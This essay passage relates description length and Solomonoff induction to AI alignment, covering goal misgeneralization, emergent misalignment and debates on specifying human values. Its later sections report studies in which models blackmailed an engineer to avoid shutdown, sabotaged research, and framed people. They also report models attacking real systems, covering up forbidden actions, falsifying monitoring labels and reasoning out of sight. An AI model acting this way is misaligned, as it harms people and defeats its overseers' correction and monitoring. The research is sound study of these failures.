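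A closer comparison is possible for sequences in which the probability of the next digit depends on a varying number of earlier digits, because an exact Bayesian method exists for this narrower class. After training on such sequences of 256 digits, the largest Transformers (the design behind most language models) and the largest LSTMs (an older design) matched the exact method's predictions almost perfectly at that length. On sequences of 1,024 digits, the LSTMs got gradually worse and the Transformers failed completely, while the exact method works at any length.

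In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) suggest that the Transformers failed because of how they represent positions in a sequence. They review a series of such experiments and explain the successes with a general result. A network that minimises its prediction errors over many sources of data will, if training succeeds, predict like a Bayesian whose prior is the mixture of sources in the training data. In one experiment, networks learned to predict a coin whose bias changed at unannounced moments. They did almost as well as the exact method when the changes followed the pattern they had trained on, and less well when the changes followed a different pattern. A trained network's prior therefore depends on its data as well as its design, and it would be a universal prior only if the training data came from a universal prior.

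No exact predictor is available for comparison with language models, so Genewein and colleagues use compression as indirect evidence. A good predictor can compress data by using short codes for whatever it expects. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that learned only from text, compressed images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG. It compressed recordings of speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. A text-trained model with 3.2 million parameters more than doubled the size of the images. Large language models have evidently learned patterns that are not specific to text.

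These percentages leave out the length of the model. Chinchilla and a compressed gigabyte of images together take up about 140 times as much space as the original images. Genewein and colleagues also cite tests of whether language models behave like Bayesian predictors. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's current forecast must equal the expected average of its forecasts after it receives more data, and the language models broke this rule. Genewein and colleagues conclude that today's models are still far from Solomonoff's method.

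Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, present a proof that training a language model approximates the universal prior. For any text, they construct a program from the trained model, the text as compressed by that model, a count of the symbols to decode, and a random seed for continuing the text. Better predictions make the compressed text shorter, which gives the program more weight. The model would be by far the longest part of the program for most texts, but the proof builds it into the reference machine, so its length is not counted. For a model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, this leaves out 112 billion bits. The invariance theorem allows this choice of machine, but only up to a constant about as large as the model. The same construction would also work for a poor predictor. A better predictor gets closer to the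 universal prior from below, but the proof does not bound the remaining gap.

Wan and Mei use Solomonoff's theory to argue for giving a model worked examples that it finds hard. They tested this advice with four models on three classification tasks, using ten examples each, and hard examples led to higher accuracy than easy ones in all 12 comparisons. One model's accuracy at identifying spam rose from 76.6% to 90.1%, while another's at recognising emotions rose only from 57.6% to 57.7%. But many theories of learning would predict that hard examples teach more, so these results give little support to Solomonoff's in particular. Young adds that comparisons between language models and Solomonoff's method miss much of what the models do. Solomonoff's method predicts a single sequence and has no separate stage for learning from a collection of texts.

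Putnam's argument that every computable prior rules out some computable pattern also applies to neural networks. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that another predictor about as fast as the network can outperform it by an unlimited amount on such a pattern. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that an imperfect predictor still has a finite bound on its errors if its loss exceeds the ideal predictor's by a bounded amount on average. Together, these results imply that no real network can meet this condition for all computable sources and sequences of unlimited length. A network might still meet it for sources with limited program length and running time.

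### An agent that ran past the coin

None of these experiments involves a goal. In the best-known experiment that does, an agent learned to run right instead of fetching a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game with obstacles on the way to the coin. When they moved the coin after training, the agent often ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill but was using it for something other than getting the coin.

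The experiment did not measure the length of either goal, so it does not show that "go right" is shorter than "get the coin". An agent that just goes right doesn't need to recognise coins, which may save some parameters. But going right also helps early in training, before an agent knows what a coin is, so the agent may have learned it first and then had no reason to change. In that case, the order of learning would explain the result, and length might have nothing to do with it. The agent's goal is also uncertain, because its behaviour is consistent with trying to go right, to reach the wall at the end, or to go where coins usually are.

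A variation of the experiment suggests that the preference for going right was fairly weak. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training levels was enough to make the agent seek it. Out of 100,000 levels, this would be 2,000 in which going right fails. If each of them merely halved the odds in favour of going right, together they would overcome any advantage of less than 2,000 bits. (This is only a rough guide, because reinforcement learning isn't Bayesian updating.)

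The agent could also have learned one of a vast number of contrived rules that fit the altered levels, such as seeking the coin only in the places where it had appeared during training. Instead, it learned to get the coin. Both results are consistent with a preference for simple rules. Such a preference favours the developers' goal over contrived alternatives, but it can also favour an unintended goal when the training data don't distinguish that goal from the intended one.

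In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent usually chose the gem. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" are about equally long in English, so their length would not have predicted this preference. Something about how the agent processed images, or how it had learned, must have made colour easier to use than shape.

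### Broad and narrow misalignment

Training data also leave open what a language model will do in other situations. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small data set) to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give harmful answers in general, or only about medicine. The narrow rule has an extra condition, so one might expect it to take longer to describe.

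In 2026, Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued that the broad solution is easier for a model to learn. They could get the narrow one only by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other topics. They also found that the broad solution was more efficient and more stable. A solution is efficient if it fits the training data well with only a small change to the parameters, and stable if it still fits the data after small random changes to the parameters.

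Converting each measure into bits requires choosing a code for the parameters. If the code treats the changes from fine-tuning as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s, a change of total size r takes about r² / (2 s² ln 2) more bits to describe than no change. If the broad solution has a size of 1 and the narrow one a size of 1.2, the broad one is about 32 bits shorter when s is 0.1, but only a third of a bit shorter when s is 1. Stability determines how precisely the code has to state each parameter. If a solution tolerates errors twice as large in each of 1,000 parameters, it needs one bit fewer for each, or 1,000 fewer in total. The measurements therefore suggest that the broad solution is shorter in codes of this kind, but they do not determine by how much. They also measure length given the original model, which may already contain a concept of harmful behaviour that a small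 change can activate, so both solutions could be long when described from scratch.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that models learn a general rule at all. They fine-tuned six models, in 12 combinations of model and data set, and tested them on 822 prompts. The further a prompt was from the training data in the original model's internal representation, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. (Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed only moderately with human ones.)

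The format of the data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, with the same content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. They also tested an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues that different misaligned models undergo similar internal changes. In one model, the changes from bad medical advice and from risky financial advice pointed in similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the changes from medical advice and from insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

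The rule "give harmful answers" doesn't distinguish between code and advice, so a model that had learned it wouldn't respond so differently to the two formats. The models seem to have learned something between a narrow rule and a general one, whose effect fades as prompts become less like the training data. Such a pattern would be hard to state briefly in English, but it might still be the smallest change to the network's parameters. A tendency to give harmful answers also isn't enough to show a goal, since these tests graded single answers and didn't check whether the models would plan to cause harm.

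### A network's own bias as the encoding

The experiments suggest a way to define length without choosing a programming language. If random parameters produce a function f with probability P(f), the length of f can be defined as −log2 P(f). A function that one random network in a million computes would be about 20 bits long. These lengths obey Kraft's inequality, because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The Dovetail researchers suggested a reference machine whose biases match those of a real learning algorithm, and this definition is one way to implement that.

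Belrose and Pope's warning about circularity applies here, because "short" now means "likely to result from random parameters". But we can still use the definition to make predictions that could be false. Mingard and colleagues measured the probabilities on untrained networks and then used them to predict what training would produce.

Extending this method to goals would be difficult. A sample of 100 million networks is too small to measure probabilities much below one in 100 million, or lengths much above about 27 bits. Random parameters also hardly ever produce an agent that pursues a goal. For a language model, sampling would have to start from the parameters it has before fine-tuning, and the lengths would then depend on its training data. The method also assigns lengths to functions, so it can't distinguish between two goals that produce the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong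 and Mindermann's problem of separating what an agent wants from how it chooses would remain.

A network's bias is no more privileged than any other encoding. Widening the distribution of parameters from 1 to 8 changes the length of nearly every function without changing which functions the network can compute, and Teney and colleagues' alternative designs would change the lengths again. Grau-Moya and colleagues similarly prove that, under mild conditions, sampling programs with different probabilities gives the same prior as switching to another universal machine. They used this freedom to get 137 times as many interesting programs, and hope future work will favour programs relevant to human tasks. Developers also partly determine which goals are simple for a network when they choose its design and data. Measuring this bias could help them predict what the network will learn, but it wouldn't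 show how common any goal is among possible minds.

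## Human values in language models

Language models learn concepts such as honesty and kindness from human writing before anyone tries to shape their goals, so they provide evidence about K(V | W), the description length of human values given a world model. People could only guess at this quantity before such models existed.

### Asking a model what is good

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had made part of the alignment problem look easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected. Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from specifying them and from caring about them. An AI that only understands human values might lie about what it knows or stay silent. Specifying them means having a function that people can use to find the value of an outcome.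 GPT-4 answers moral questions openly and nearly as well as an average person. Barnett therefore expected that people would soon be able to describe or show an outcome to one of its successors and use the verdict as an adequate "human value function", but did not claim that GPT-4 cares about that function.

Barnett's argument relies on a reading of MIRI's earlier work. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre. The genie grants the wish but doesn't keep her alive and unhurt. Yudkowsky wrote that a finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make, but that the message need not be short. Barnett takes this to mean that the task was to capture an ordinary person's judgements, which he thinks GPT-4 had nearly done. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene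 from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at that kind of task.

Barnett concluded that the complexity of value thesis shows only that an AI has to learn human values, because nobody can write them out by hand. That rules out very naive approaches to alignment but reveals little about how hard other approaches are.

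### How short the specification is

A commenter called Linch, whose summary Barnett largely endorsed, argued that someone who learned in 2000 that a 100-line Python program specified human values perfectly should have concluded that those values were fairly simple. Linch thought that people in 2023 had a rough version of such a program inside GPT-4's parameters, and that it had to be simpler than the whole model because GPT-4 also contained information about much besides human values.

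This is a weak bound on K(V), the description length starting from nothing. A model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, takes 1.1 trillion bits to write down, about 180 times as many as the human genome. The part that concerns values is presumably much smaller, but nobody knows how to separate it from the rest, and a concept like fairness may depend on much of the model's information about people.

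The bound on the length given the model is far tighter. The question "How good is this outcome?" has 25 characters, or 200 bits at eight bits a character. A few lines of code to pass the question to the model and read a number from its answer might add a couple of thousand bits. Strictly, this limits the length of the model's judgements, J, which may differ from V. Up to a constant,

K(V | W) ≤ K(J | W) + K(V | J, W).

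The last term is the length of the corrections that would turn the model's judgements into human values. Barnett's observation shows that the first term on the right is only a few thousand bits, compared with many millions in the estimates from genes and culture. It also suggests that ordinary cases need few corrections, though the corrections for unusual cases could still be long.

### An encoding made from human text

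The paperclip goal also has a short description. "How many paperclips does it contain?" has 36 characters, or 288 bits, which is 88 bits more than the question about goodness in this encoding. English has short words for things people often talk about, and "good" appears in a wide range of contexts in the human text used to train a model.

A world model learned from human text is therefore an encoding that favours human concepts. Using the model as background knowledge, as in Wan and Mei's proof, means not counting its length. A model of a trillion bits is far longer than most estimates of the length of human values, so K(V | W) could be small for nearly any K(V). A model trained only on weather records and chess games would contain hardly any of the relevant concepts, and describing V might take almost as many bits with that model as without it.

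This encoding is a natural choice for the AIs that companies are building now, though it would be a strange one for estimating what possible minds in general want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default. Soares also accepts that one argument for alien values doesn't apply to language models, because it depends on the first powerful AI being a mathematically simple program that developed with very little exposure to humanity.

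In the comments on Barnett's post, Hubinger agreed that human values get easier to point to as world models improve, but said this alone doesn't help, because rival goals get easier to point to as well. Hubinger did conclude from the success of language models that the goal of pure prediction might be relatively simple. That goal seemed much easier to point to than human values, though Hubinger could not tell whether it was also easier to point to than a schemer's goal.

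The 88 bits can't settle that comparison, because they count characters in an English question and not parameters in a trained network.

### Knowing and wanting

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He said the difficulty had always been getting something into an AI's preferences. In his view, complexity matters because nobody has a reliable way to do that, and an unreliable method is more dangerous when it has to transfer something complicated instead of a single bit. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, because the machine might need them but they were never the main obstacle.

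Barnett answered that this missed the distinction between understanding and specifying. The old texts partly support both sides. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", which fits Barnett's reading. He also warned in the paper's abstract that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them, which fits Yudkowsky's reading.

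Another commenter summarized the disagreement in terms of bits. In this summary, Yudkowsky claimed that an AI is very unlikely to end up caring about human values by chance because they are such a small target, and Barnett replied that the target is now large because a short piece of code can call GPT and ask it what is good. Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, objected that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good also takes very few bits, and nobody thinks that this solves part of the alignment problem.

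Bensinger's objection is a good one against treating a short description as progress in itself, but the analogy has limits. A stranger on the phone would lack the context for most decisions and could never keep up with a fast AI. A language model inside the AI could use the same world model and check every step of a plan. That would make the reference useful to an AI built to follow it, but the objection still applies to an AI that has no reason to consult it.

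Some commenters doubted that "knows but does not care" was an established fact about GPT-4. One asked what evidence about its internal structure could justify saying that it only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. If researchers can change a model's behaviour by training, that is some evidence that they can change what motivates it. The evidence is stronger if the change also appears in situations that the training didn't cover.

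### Whether a short specification takes hold

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In a fictional dilemma, some earlier Claude models would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers further trained two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models. They then measured how often the resulting models blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime in scenarios that gave them the chance.

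The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then had the model write its example responses under extra instructions that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses gave reasons for behaving well, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

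The most efficient data set consisted of conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice in line with the constitution. The AI itself faced no temptations. Three million tokens (words or fragments of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the examples that resembled the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. Quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19%.

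In another experiment, the team trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, then on ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much information the training added. Fine-tuning is a fixed procedure that turns an old model and a data set into a new model, so

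K(new model | old model) ≤ length of the data set + constant.

Three million tokens are about 2.25 million words, or 22 million bits at 10 bits a word. The description length of the conversations could be much lower, because Claude generated them from the constitution and a set of prompts. A program with access to Claude could regenerate them from those texts and a random seed. If the texts came to 30,000 words, 300,000 bits would be enough, which is less than a millionth of the length of a trillion-bit model. So a fairly short specification can change how a model acts in situations unlike its training data, presumably because it refers to concepts the model already has.

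It is less clear that the specification became the model's goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. This gap remained in the later model Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character of Claude. A model could therefore store part of the specification as a fact about someone called Claude, which is close to the distinction Yudkowsky drew. But a model's answers about its own beliefs may not reveal its goals.

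Training on dilemmas close to the test also made misbehaviour harder to detect, because it improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on.

Seven months later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gave a less hopeful account of alignment training at the same company, saying that it "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Case studies on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describe frontier models from several developers sabotaging code,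 assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues compared training methods on a few tests of older models, and the best methods carried over well. Lindsey summarised wider experience and gave no comparable rates. The experiments on bad medical advice had similarly mixed results, with effects that spread beyond the training data but were weaker in situations less like it. I would give more weight to Lindsey's judgement for predicting how a new model will behave, and more to the experiments as evidence that the training method matters.

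Written reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide to what a model is pursuing. The advice-trained model gave a long and thoughtful explanation for rejecting blackmail. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and a model with that ability could give good reasons while acting on different ones.

### Cases that nobody has judged

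Even if a model adopted its own judgements of good and bad as its goal, those judgements might fail under strong optimisation. Soares argued that the hard part of specifying values is singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for". A model can give a sensible answer about whom to call when a friend is in labour and the car has a flat tyre without having singled out such concepts. GPT-4's training rewarded answers that people liked after limited thought. Such answers usually agree with people's considered values in familiar situations, but a powerful optimiser would search for the outcomes where the two differ.

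Barnett replied that GPT-4 understands much subtler moral questions than the one about the car, and that it can nearly match ordinary humans here. Soares didn't dispute the comparison. He thought that ordinary humans can't directly state what is worth optimising for either, at least in a form that a superintelligence could safely use. Sufficiently careful people might manage it indirectly, for example by defining the goal as whatever they would endorse after long reflection. Defining it as what GPT's *model* of a human would endorse might change the definition's length by only a few words but give a much worse result, because small errors in how the model represents human reflection could compound.

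When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares proposed training a model only on pre-1990 text and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted that the upcoming multimodal models would come up with indirect definitions unaided, though he considered this only loosely related to the ability that matters.

Hubinger is more optimistic about what reflection would produce in existing models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after idealised reflection over what a median human would want, though he considers it a close call. This is an informed impression of something nobody has been able to observe. He remains very worried about future models.

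The reference "whatever the model calls good" also doesn't specify which model or language to use. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) uses 300,000 real conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses vary with both. Small differences in emphasis, such as between warmth and rigour, may be harmless in advice about a new job, but an AI that optimised the future for one version's judgements could greatly magnify them.

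Testing on more cases would help only up to a point. If a model agreed with people on all of 100,000 randomly chosen cases, testers could be 95% confident that it disagreed on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 cases of that kind. In the railway example with 30 switches, a goal that disagrees with the human one about one state in a billion can still be catastrophic. Ruling out such a rare disagreement would take about three billion cases, and the sample would have to include the kinds of outcome that only a very powerful agent could bring about.
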